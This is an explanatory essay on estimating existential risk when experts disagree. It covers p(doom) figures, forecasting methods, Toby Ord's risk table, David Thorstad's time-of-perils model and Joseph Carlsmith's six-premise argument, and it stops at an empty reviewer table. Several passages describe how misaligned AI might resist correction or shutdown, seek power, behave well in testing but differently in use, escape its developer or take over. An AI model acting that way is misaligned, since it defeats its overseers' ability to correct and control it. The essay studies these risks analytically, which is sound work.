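# Forming a personal estimate of existential risk when experts disagree

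## The disagreement, and the terms needed to take it apart

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or the permanent loss of its prospects. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, count futures in which people survive but remain permanently in a drastically worse condition as existential catastrophes. The usual candidates for a cause include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) beyond human control. Nobody has seen such a catastrophe happen, and informed people put the chance of one this century anywhere from a small fraction of 1% to near certainty. Much of the recent argument concerns AI, where the estimate is nicknamed p(doom).

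On September 8, 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on giving AI systems the goals people intend, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). A month earlier, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, told CNN 10% to 20%, but added that anybody who gives such a number is making a wild guess. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists Hinton's range alongside an estimate of 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, and the view of Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, and AI accounted for about three of those five percentage points. Growiec and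 Prettner, who report that figure, also list an estimate of 0.38% from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts.

### One number, several questions

Part of this spread arises because people are describing different outcomes. Hubinger meant the death of every human being. Samuel Marks, a colleague who backed the warning, spoke of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) repeated his phrase. Other people mean the collapse of civilization, or loss of control over society. Some forecasting studies also include questions about events that kill a tenth of the world's population, which would be the worst disaster in history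 but quite possibly one that humanity would recover from.

These events overlap but are not the same. Extinction is always an existential catastrophe, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Loss of control might kill no one, at least at first. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has now joined its board, distinguished loss of control from death when he wrote that he expected superintelligence built without more robust alignment to mean a permanent loss of control, and that most people *could* die if that happened. Someone with those beliefs might answer "very likely" if asked about loss of control and "maybe" if asked about mass death.

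Differences in dates make estimates just as hard to compare. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation prompted Hubinger's post, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, and the Metaculus question runs to 2100. A reader can't convert an estimate for one date into an estimate for another without knowing what the forecaster thinks is going to happen. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance by 2036 would imply about 54% by 2100, and a 10% chance by 2100 would imply about 1.4% by 2036. Hardly anyone thinks the danger is that constant, though. A person who expects one dangerous transition in the 2030s, and safety for whoever gets through it, might give nearly the same number for both dates.

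Figures also change as people repeat them. Growiec and Prettner took theirs from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. They give LeCun's estimate as "a confident 0%" in their text and as below 0.01% in their table. They give Hinton's as about 50%, well above what he told CNN.

Clearer definitions do not close the gap, though. The superforecasters' 0.38% and Hubinger's 10% are both estimates of risk from AI, and the superforecasters' estimate covers a longer period, to 2100, which should have made it higher. The estimates were made four years apart, and fast AI progress in that time may explain some of the difference. The rest must come from how people reason about an event with no precedent.

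### Inside and outside views

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes singular information, which is evidence about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the plot and the author are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional information. In the paper's terms, a forecaster taking the internal approach builds a prediction from the details of the particular problem, while one taking the external approach treats the problem as one of many and starts from how the others turned out.

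They thought people lean far too heavily on the internal approach, even when the singular evidence is thin. Their example was a building project that finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out, the weather holds and so on. Each failure is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and people don't combine the chances correctly by intuition.

The terms "inside view" and "outside view" come from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which also tells a widely repeated story. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel on judgment and decision-making. About a year in, he asked each member to write down how many months the team needed to finish a draft, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked one member, an expert on curriculum development, how long other teams that started from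 nothing had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that the others he could recall had all taken between seven and ten years. He rated this team slightly below average, if anything. He had known all this when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate. The group let the subject drop, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

Kahneman and Tversky had a procedure for putting the two kinds of information together. The forecaster picks a reference class (the set of past cases taken to be similar), finds its average, makes an intuitive estimate of the present case, and then judges how well such intuitions have predicted outcomes, on a scale, ρ, from 0 to 1. The corrected estimate is

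class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average).

Suppose books of a certain kind sell 4,000 copies on average, and a publisher guesses that a new one will sell 12,000. If the publisher can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. If the publisher's guesses are useless, ρ is zero and the publisher should forecast the average.

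We don't have the inputs to apply this method to an existential catastrophe. No one has a track record from which to estimate ρ. The class average depends on which reference class we choose, and the candidates have very different averages. They include new technologies that frightened people and turned out fine, species that have gone extinct, and animals that lost out to more intelligent ones. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems are "essentially unique" in this way, and gave the date of a cure for leukemia as an example. In such cases, they wrote, the expert has only singular information to go on. Someone who calls a 10% estimate absurd "on the outside view" has therefore already chosen, usually without saying so, what to compare AI to.

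The lesson of the building schedule also favors neither side. An argument for catastrophe that requires six things to all go wrong has the same weakness as the builder's plan, and its author may well overestimate its likelihood. But surviving the century requires avoiding every hazard on a long list, and people who find each one far-fetched can underestimate the total risk for the same reason.

People who discuss existential risk also use "inside view" in a quite different sense, to mean what a person thinks after working the matter out alone instead of taking it from others. Neel Nanda, in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, recalls that newcomers to the field were told they needed to "form an inside view", and that he found this so stressful he nearly gave up on the field. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), "inside view" likewise meant answering from one's own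 model of the world without deferring to anyone. This sense does not depend on reference classes, since a person can form a view alone by studying base rates, or defer to a colleague who has an elaborate model.

By 2021, people were using "outside view" and "inside view" so inconsistently that *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposed dropping both phrases. Kokotajlo listed what people had been calling the outside view, which included using reference classes, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, adjusting an estimate to offset a suspected bias, and feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both his outside-view list and his inside-view list. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still had anything to do with reference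 classes.

Kokotajlo's complaint goes beyond sloppy language. Reference-class forecasting earned its reputation on problems with plenty of past cases, and he objected to people using that reputation to support hunches. Someone who says "On the outside view, that is very unlikely" may only be reporting that the idea seems weird to them, but the phrase makes it sound like a finding. He wanted people to say which method they had used, whether it was a reference class, an analogy, a trend, deference or a wild guess. One could reply that misuse is a poor reason to retire a useful term, and that even a loose reminder to look at other cases does forecasters some good. That is fair, but the reminder only helps if they can then say which cases they looked at.

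### Impressions, cruxes and conditional forecasts

A view formed without deference is called an independent impression. It is what a person would believe on the arguments alone, before giving weight to what others believe. An all-things-considered estimate is what the same person believes after giving them that weight. An independent impression may draw on other people's reasons, but not on the mere fact that they hold an opinion. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *independent impression*, the term was little used until about 2017, around when Gregory Lewis drew the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". The distinction also appears in the philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination*, which describes someone who judges a claim to be true, learns that most experts disagree, and concludes that the experts are probably right,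 yet still finds that the claim seems true. This remaining sense that the claim is true is an inclination, and the paper argues that inclinations can make a group of inquirers more accurate.

If one researcher studies a question and arrives at 20%, and four others with no strong views move to 20% out of respect, a newcomer who hears all five will count five pieces of evidence when there is only one. If all five instead give their independent impressions, and label them as such, the newcomer can see how much evidence there is. The all-things-considered figure, which also takes colleagues' views into account, is normally the one to use for deciding what to do. One person can honestly hold both figures, so a public number with no label is hard to interpret. The gap between Hinton's reported 50% and 10% to 20%, for example, could reflect a change of mind, a different question, or the same belief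 before and after allowing for what colleagues think.

Two people who have compared independent impressions and still disagree can start looking for cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the main question. To find out whether something is a crux, one asks for conditional forecasts: the probability of the main event if the answer turns out to be yes, and again if it turns out to be no. The law of total probability ties these to the overall estimate. With U for the main event and C for the crux,

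P(U) = P(C) P(U|C) + P(not C) P(U|not C).

Let U be an existential catastrophe by 2100, and C the event that, before 2031, some AI system escapes its developer's control for at least a month. A forecaster gives C a 20% chance, and puts U at 30% if C happens and 5% if it doesn't. The overall estimate of U has to be 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10, or 10%. By 2031 the forecaster should have raised that estimate to 30% or lowered it to 5%, depending on whether C happened. The overall estimate must lie between the two conditional ones, so anyone who says 10% overall, 30% if C happens and 15% if it doesn't has made a mistake.

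All of this can hold even if C does not cause the catastrophe. An escape that did no harm could still raise the estimate by showing that developers control their systems poorly. Preventing that escape would not necessarily make anyone safer.

A headline number can also be broken down into conditional forecasts. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger, in a follow-up, called the risk from present models low and said the worry was superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. So the 10% is roughly the chance that such a superintelligence arises within ten years multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone. It could be 20% times 50%, or 90% times 11%. Those are very different views, and evidence that should alarm someone who holds one might be nothing new to someone who holds the other.

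Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) down further. In their scheme AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives with probability p₁, takes over the important decisions with probability p₂, and has the wrong goals from the start with probability p₃. If its goals are right at first, it may still prove impossible to correct later, with probability p₄. Then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Setting all four probabilities to 0.5 gives 19%, and setting them to 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 gives 20%. The economists chose these inputs as illustrations, and they aren't anybody's actual beliefs. Two people with these numbers would think they agreed. But if the AI then arrives, p₁ becomes 1 for both, and the first person's estimate rises to 37.5% while the second's stays at 20%.

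### Why nobody can score the answer

For most forecasts, we can find out whose numbers are better by waiting and comparing them with what happens. Kahneman and Tversky noted that weather forecasters give well-judged ranges for the next day's temperature, and attributed this to repetition and quick feedback. When people without those advantages name a range they are 98% sure of, the truth typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time.

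An existential catastrophe happens at most once, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 10% was a good estimate. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to record the result. This also distorts forecasters' incentives. Growiec and Prettner relay a warning that Metaculus users can safely predict survival, since "points won't matter if everybody dies". If humanity survives in an unrecoverable state, people could still score the forecasts, but they would have to know that recovery was impossible, which is itself a forecast.

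If no existential catastrophe happens by 2100, we will know that only in 2100, and it will be weak evidence about whose estimate was better. Someone who put the risk at 10% expected survival with 90% probability, and someone who put it at 0.4% expected it with 99.6% probability, so survival would favor the lower estimate by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1. It would be strong evidence only against the highest estimates, such as a 99.99% chance of doom by a stated date. For everyone else, the question is untestable in the sense that no result they could live to see would show whose number was right. Many cruxes, however, resolve within a few years.

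### Risk and the pivotal period

People often mix arguments about the level of risk with arguments about whether the present is a pivotal period, when people's actions have unusual influence over the long-run future. A strong version of the pivotal-period claim, which philosophers call the hinge of history hypothesis, is that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live.

High risk alone does not make a period pivotal. If an unstoppable object from space had a one-in-five chance of destroying the Earth this century, the risk would be enormous, but nobody's choices could change it. People can also have great influence when the risk of extinction is tiny, for instance if one generation writes rules that no later one can change. Calling a period pivotal also compares it with other periods. Someone could believe that this century carries a 20% risk and that people can do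 something about it, yet have good reason to doubt that this century is pivotal because they expect the next one to be even more dangerous and people then to be better equipped to act.

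## Toby Ord's table of risks for the next hundred years

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated the hazards one by one in his book *The Precipice* (2020) and put the total risk of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 6 for the next hundred years. With a slow hazard such as climate change, he asks whether the point of no return will come within the hundred years. His main figures are these:

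| Hazard | Ord's estimate | What it mostly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | Fossil and geological records |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Climate science, then judgment |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Climate science, then judgment |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Judgment |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | History, then judgment |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Judgment |
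| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Judgment |
| Unforeseen dangers of human making | 1 in 30 | Judgment |
| Other known dangers of human making | 1 in 50 | Judgment |

If the hazards are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is the product of the chances of getting through each, or about 82%. That leaves an 18% chance of catastrophe, which is close enough to 1 in 6 for figures this rough. AI accounts for more than half of that 18%, and engineered pandemics and the two catch-all rows account for most of the rest, so nearly all of the total comes from judgment.

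*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes a passage in which Ord asks readers not to take the numbers as "completely objective", since they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". He thought each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%. This includes the estimates of many people who think they disagree with him, but not the 0.38% estimate from the superforecasters of 2022. Ord also assumed that people would respond to the dangers, and wrote that his figures would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual.

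### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Natural hazards are the only part of the table for which anyone can calculate a firm limit on the risk. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. They chose this approach over adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other hazards because any such list might leave out a hazard nobody has thought of.

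Suppose natural extinction is equally likely every year, at a rate μ. The chance of lasting t years is then

e^(−μt).

With t = 200,000 and a yearly rate of 1 in 87,000, μt is about 2.3 and the chance of survival is about 10%. At a yearly rate of 1 in 14,000, the chance of survival is about one in a million, so a rate that high is almost impossible to reconcile with our having survived. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the upper limit on the yearly rate, set at a 10% chance of survival, falls to 1 in 870,000.

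The 10% is the chance of surviving that long if the rate is 1 in 87,000. The chance that the true rate is higher also depends on how plausible high rates seemed beforehand.

This limit is weaker than it looks, because a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 1 in 870 per century, more than ten times Ord's figure for all natural risks. Getting near 1 in 10,000 per century requires using the two-million-year record, which gives about 1 in 8,700, or looking at other species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that a typical species in the human lineage lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, which also suggests a risk of around 1 in 10,000 per century. Estimates for mammals range from about 1 in 5,600 to far lower. Several lines of evidence therefore give decent support to Ord's estimate of natural risk, though our own species' survival would not be enough to establish it.

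Our survival record may be biased, because any species able to study its past must have survived, however dangerous that past was. To account for this, the three researchers added a step to their model, such as language or science, that a species must reach before it can study its own history. If extinction usually came within a thousand years and the step usually took a million, the few species that reached it would have done so quickly and would have short histories. Our long history therefore suggests that we did not face such a high extinction rate. If the step can come at any time, correcting for the bias loosens the limits by less than a factor of two. The limits would become uninformative only if the step always took close to 200,000 years. The researchers find that implausible, partly because signs of modern behavior appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they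 became widespread in Europe.

### Why AI and engineered pathogens have no such limit

The calculation works only for hazards that have stayed the same or become less dangerous over that long history. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. With t = 81 in the same formula, a 10% chance of survival corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1 in 35. That yearly risk would almost certainly destroy humanity within a century, so we can't use our survival since 1945 to distinguish Ord's 1 in 1,000 from a figure hundreds of times larger.

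The record for engineered pathogens is even shorter, and the danger isn't constant, because every year more people can do what only experts could do before. Pathogens have escaped from laboratories, and Ord thinks this has happened more often than most people realize. But those escapes were accidents, and nobody has data on the several further steps between an accident and the end of humanity. There is no record of AI capable of taking control from humanity.

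Other cases can stand in for the missing record. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) looked at what happened when a newly capable species arose, including the share of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived. He then averaged several such classes, setting some of the weights by intuition, so the estimate draws on real history but still depends on judgment about which cases to include and how much each should count.

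Drawing on the views of AI researchers, Ord estimated a roughly even chance that AI able to outperform people at almost every task would arrive within the century. If it did, he put the chance of catastrophe at about 1 in 5, which makes the overall risk from AI about 1 in 10.

Ord's argument for the 1 in 5 starts with the fact that humans control the planet because of their mental abilities, and would give up that advantage by building AI that surpasses them. Nobody knew how to ensure that such a system's goals would match people's. A system with the wrong goals would also have reason to resist correction, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and influence, and impossible to reach once someone has switched the system off. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he could not know what form powerful AI would take, when it would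 come, how fast it would advance, or how its values might differ from ours.

These considerations make a catastrophe credible, but they don't show that its probability is 1 in 5 rather than 1 in 50. Someone who accepts the even chance of such AI but then gives catastrophe a 1 in 100 chance will arrive at 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' estimate. Joseph Carlsmith later split the question into six steps so that people could see more exactly where they disagree.

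Ord started from what AI researchers believed, so his 1 in 10 estimate adds less to their views than an independent impression would.

### What Ord has said since 2020

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed the four best-known human-made hazards. He gave no new numbers and thought none of the old ones had "moved that far". He judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction.

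Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had stopped providing it. Ord had kept his 2020 estimate of nuclear risk low partly because there was no known way for a war with existing arsenals to kill everyone, but bigger arsenals would weaken that reason. Scientists had produced several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. But governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and AI was making it easier for more people to build biological weapons.

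In 2024, Ord took some comfort from the rise of language models. The game-playing systems he had in mind when he wrote the book were agents, which act to achieve goals, and they had no information about human values. Language models were not inherently agents, and they were trained on a vast amount of text about what people care about. But he saw the race between the largest technology companies as a reason for concern.

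In the podcast episode *Toby Ord* (2025), Ord was no longer reassured. He said that companies had since trained language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, and that this had made them more like agents again. He called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative now" and thought AI was the biggest risk of this decade. He described four dangers: AI taking over, people using AI to take over, AI helping someone make a weapon such as an engineered virus, and people gradually losing control to AI systems that outcompete them. He did not know which was worst. An AI takeover clearly belongs in his table's row for unaligned AI, but an engineered virus belongs under pandemics, even if AI helped design it. Someone who puts "AI risk" at 15% and counts all four dangers may therefore agree with Ord's table.

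His view of when AI will arrive also affects the figure. In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will begin to transform the world. *Monday AI Radar 18* gives his 80% range for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, as 3 to 100 years. If the remaining 20% splits evenly between earlier and later dates, he now thinks there is about a 90% chance of AGI within a century. Multiplying that by the old 1 in 5 would give 18% for AI instead of 10%. However, this calculation only combines numbers he gave six years apart, and the 1 in 5 may have changed too. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), recorded in July, he doubted that AI systems improving themselves would set off a runaway rise in intelligence. People whose main worry is such a rise would lower their estimate if they agreed with him.

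### Whether the danger is temporary

A 1 in 6 risk this century is very different from the same risk every century. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%, and the chance of surviving thirty would be about 0.4%.

Ord expects existential risk per century to fall. In *The Precipice* he guessed that humanity has about an even chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. He gives us a 5 in 6 chance of getting through this century, which implies about a 60% chance of then getting through all the later ones. He hopes we will reach what he calls existential security, in which the risk is low and stays low.

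David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, worked out how much depends on this assumption in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He began with a simple model, which he had credited to Ord himself and Thomas Adamczewski in an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). Each century that humanity survives is worth v. Every century carries the same risk r, and after extinction there is no more value. The future is then worth

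v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century that comes to 4v, and at 0.1% to nearly 1,000v.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival brings this century's value and the value of everything after it, which together make v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The action is therefore worth

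fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out because a higher r means more danger to remove but a proportionally shorter future afterward. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth 50v. Both gains equal 0.5v, or half a century's value. If people compare equal cuts in percentage points, a higher estimate weakens the case for acting, because removing one point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

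Thorstad's result shows that a high risk that never falls gives little reason to treat this century as enormously important, though it doesn't show that the risk is low. The result holds even if later centuries are worth more. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 49,950v when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5v when it is 20%.

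A brief danger is another matter. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, after which it drops for good and the future is worth V_safe. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) V_safe.

The first part can never exceed v. The second is the extra chance of getting through the whole dangerous period, multiplied by the value of the safe future beyond it. These are Thorstad's figures for removing a tenth of this century's risk, when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century:

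| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity is so unlikely to survive it that how safe the future would be afterward hardly matters. Someone who puts this century's risk at 20%, and concludes that reducing it matters more than almost anything else, must therefore also believe that the danger will be short and that the future after it will be very safe. This belief is called the time of perils hypothesis, and it needs its own evidence.

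### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

People with high estimates of existential risk usually attribute it to powerful new technology. Thorstad asks why the risk shouldn't then keep rising, since later technology will be even more powerful.

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought a civilization had to spread beyond its home planet to survive. With people on several planets, no single disaster would reach everyone. Thorstad agrees that this would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord's figure for all natural risks is already only 1 in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a machine that controlled all life on Earth. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, since nothing travels faster than light, but people won't build them for many millennia, so the dangerous period would be long. A defender of space settlement could answer that the months-long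 trip to Mars makes a good quarantine, so even a colony there would offer some protection from a pandemic. It would do little against AI, though, which is the largest risk in the table.

Ord puts more hope in wiser institutions. He compares humanity to a young person who can still acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad objects that nobody has explained how these virtues would cut the risk by the enormous factor required. India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people. A single world government would therefore have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country has now, and so less than seven times as much reason to protect them.

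That seems to me the wrong way to measure what unity would do.

Two rivals may race to build a technology that both fear, and an enforceable agreement would stop the race even if neither came to care more about survival. Ord made a similar point in 2025, when he argued that the United States and China share an interest in a deal that keeps both from rushing to superintelligent AI. It is harder to say whether such agreements can last. New START could run for at most fifteen years, while the time of perils hypothesis requires safety that lasts for thousands.

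In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend more on safety, and risk rises for a while before falling toward zero. Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he points out that the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, while the large entries in Ord's table come from technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth can push one toward it. And each country has an incentive to leave the spending to others. In a discussion of the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad traced the model's optimistic result to its assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast, which people dispute for AI and engineered pathogens.

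Advanced AI might itself end the danger. A government run by AI or with its help could watch for dangerous projects, enforce agreements and perhaps keep its own goals fixed for a very long time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a world under a single such authority in 2014. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote, saying it raises questions too difficult to address in one paper. This leaves a large gap in his case, because AI accounts for most of Ord's total and humanity may have to get through the arrival of superintelligence only once. If that goes well, people will have powerful help against other risks. One reply to the argument is that a government stable enough to keep the peace for a million years could also preserve terrible values for that long, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Another is that people who have controlled one generation of AI systems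 may still fail to control the next.

Defenders of the hypothesis don't need to be confident that any of these arguments works. Someone who gives only a 10% chance to the most favorable case in Thorstad's figures, worth 160v, still gets an expected value of 16v from it. Thorstad has replied to this kind of point that a person who gives the time of perils a 1 in 100,000 chance must reduce the value of preventing catastrophe by about the same factor. But justifying a chance that small takes a strong argument, and his objections mostly show that the case for a safe future is incomplete.

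### Whether the published figures are too high

Thorstad also thinks that people overestimate the risks themselves, and he has written about this on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*. In Bio(un)ethical's *David Thorstad*, a podcast interview, he discusses the mistake of confusing the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over many, which can be far larger. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion years, the average risk per century must be below about 1 in 700,000. He also discusses two other mistakes: forgetting that a humanity saved from one hazard still faces all the others, and assuming too much about how large future populations will be. Those two inflate estimates of the value of preventing a catastrophe more than estimates of how likely one is.

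Climate change is a good test of the complaint about probabilities because it has more science behind it than the other human-made hazards. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argued in 2019 that human-made risks probably exceed natural ones, they cited a rough suggestion of a 1% chance of 20°C of warming, enough to make most of the planet uninhabitable. Total warming is roughly the climate sensitivity, which is the warming from each doubling of carbon dioxide, multiplied by the number of doublings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) now considers it 95% likely that the sensitivity is below 5°C. Even at 5°C, warming of 20°C would take four doublings, or sixteen times the preindustrial concentration. The worst of the four standard emissions scenarios has fewer than two doublings by 2100, and Ord judged in 2024 that the world was heading for somewhere between the two mildest.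 Thorstad adds that warming of 10°C to 20°C might require burning all the fossil fuel on Earth, and that Ord thinks even this could fall short of an existential catastrophe.

So the 1% was much too high, and anyone who relied on it should lower their estimate of climate risk, though it is less clear by how much. A commenter on the forum version of *The Precipice Revisited* pointed out that the IPCC now expects worse damage at a given level of warming, which offsets some of the good news. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 was also already well below that 1%.

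Setting the climate entry to zero would leave Ord's total at about 1 in 6. Cutting the AI entry from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 would lower the total to about 1 in 10, but AI risk has no measurable quantity equivalent to climate sensitivity.

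## Joseph Carlsmith's six-step estimate and its reviewers

Ord gave a single estimate, a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe once highly capable AI arrives. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith split a similar judgment into six premises and gave each a probability. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. He estimated the probability of one kind of catastrophe by 2070, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and humanity permanently loses control to them.

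Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

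| Premise | In plain words | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | By 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. High-impact failures | Some systems in use do seek power this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% |
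| 5. Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith had doubts about the second premise because collections of specialized tools might do most of the work without planning or strategic awareness. He found the third premise much harder to judge. Developers choose systems by how they behave and don't directly control or understand the systems' objectives, so a system could behave well in testing and differently in use. But training hard against visible power-seeking might remove most of it, and companies have reasons not to release systems they don't trust.

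The fifth premise requires far more harm than the fourth, which sets the threshold at a trillion dollars of damage. That is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and Carlsmith cites an estimate of $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. After damage on that scale, governments might ban products or sign treaties, much as nuclear accidents led countries to build fewer reactors. He thought those responses could fail if AI improved too quickly, or if careful developers fell behind because safe systems cost more or worked less well than risky ones. The sixth premise would be false if the AI systems created a good future without us. He admitted he hadn't thought much about this premise.

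Carlsmith wanted readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. His own best guess moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood", and using low or high values for every premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the separate premises. Raising the third premise alone from 40% to 80% would be enough for a revision of that size.

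### How moderate differences multiply

Suppose a second person answers 90%, 90%, 80%, 80%, 70% and 95%. None of these answers is more than double Carlsmith's, and the last is the same, but their product is about 34%, which is 6.7 times his.

Dividing the second person's answer for each premise by Carlsmith's gives six ratios, which multiply to 6.7. Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition, so each premise's share of the gap is the logarithm of its ratio divided by 1.904, the logarithm of 6.7.

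| Premise | Carlsmith | Second person | Ratio | Logarithm | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 90% | 1.38 | 0.325 | 17% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.13 | 0.118 | 6% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 80% | 2.00 | 0.693 | 36% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 80% | 1.23 | 0.208 | 11% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 70% | 1.75 | 0.560 | 29% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

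The two should focus their discussion on the third and fifth premises. If the second person lowered their estimate for alignment difficulty to 40%, their total would fall from 34% to 17%. Lowering their estimate for incentives to 80% would reduce the total only to 31%.

Percentage points are a poor guide to how much a disagreement on one premise changes the total. Because the premises are multiplied together, the ratio between the two answers is what matters. The two people are 25 points apart on timelines, a ratio of 1.38, but a 25-point gap between 5% and 30% would be a ratio of 6. Small differences in the same direction also compound. Answers a fifth higher than Carlsmith's on each of the first five premises would multiply his total by about 2.5.

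### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy invited reviews of the report from philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers. Twelve reviewers made theirs public, two of them anonymously, and most gave a probability for each premise. The table also includes a group of superforecasters who reviewed the report later. All figures are percentages. The reviewers didn't always get their overall figure by multiplying their probabilities for the premises.

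| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
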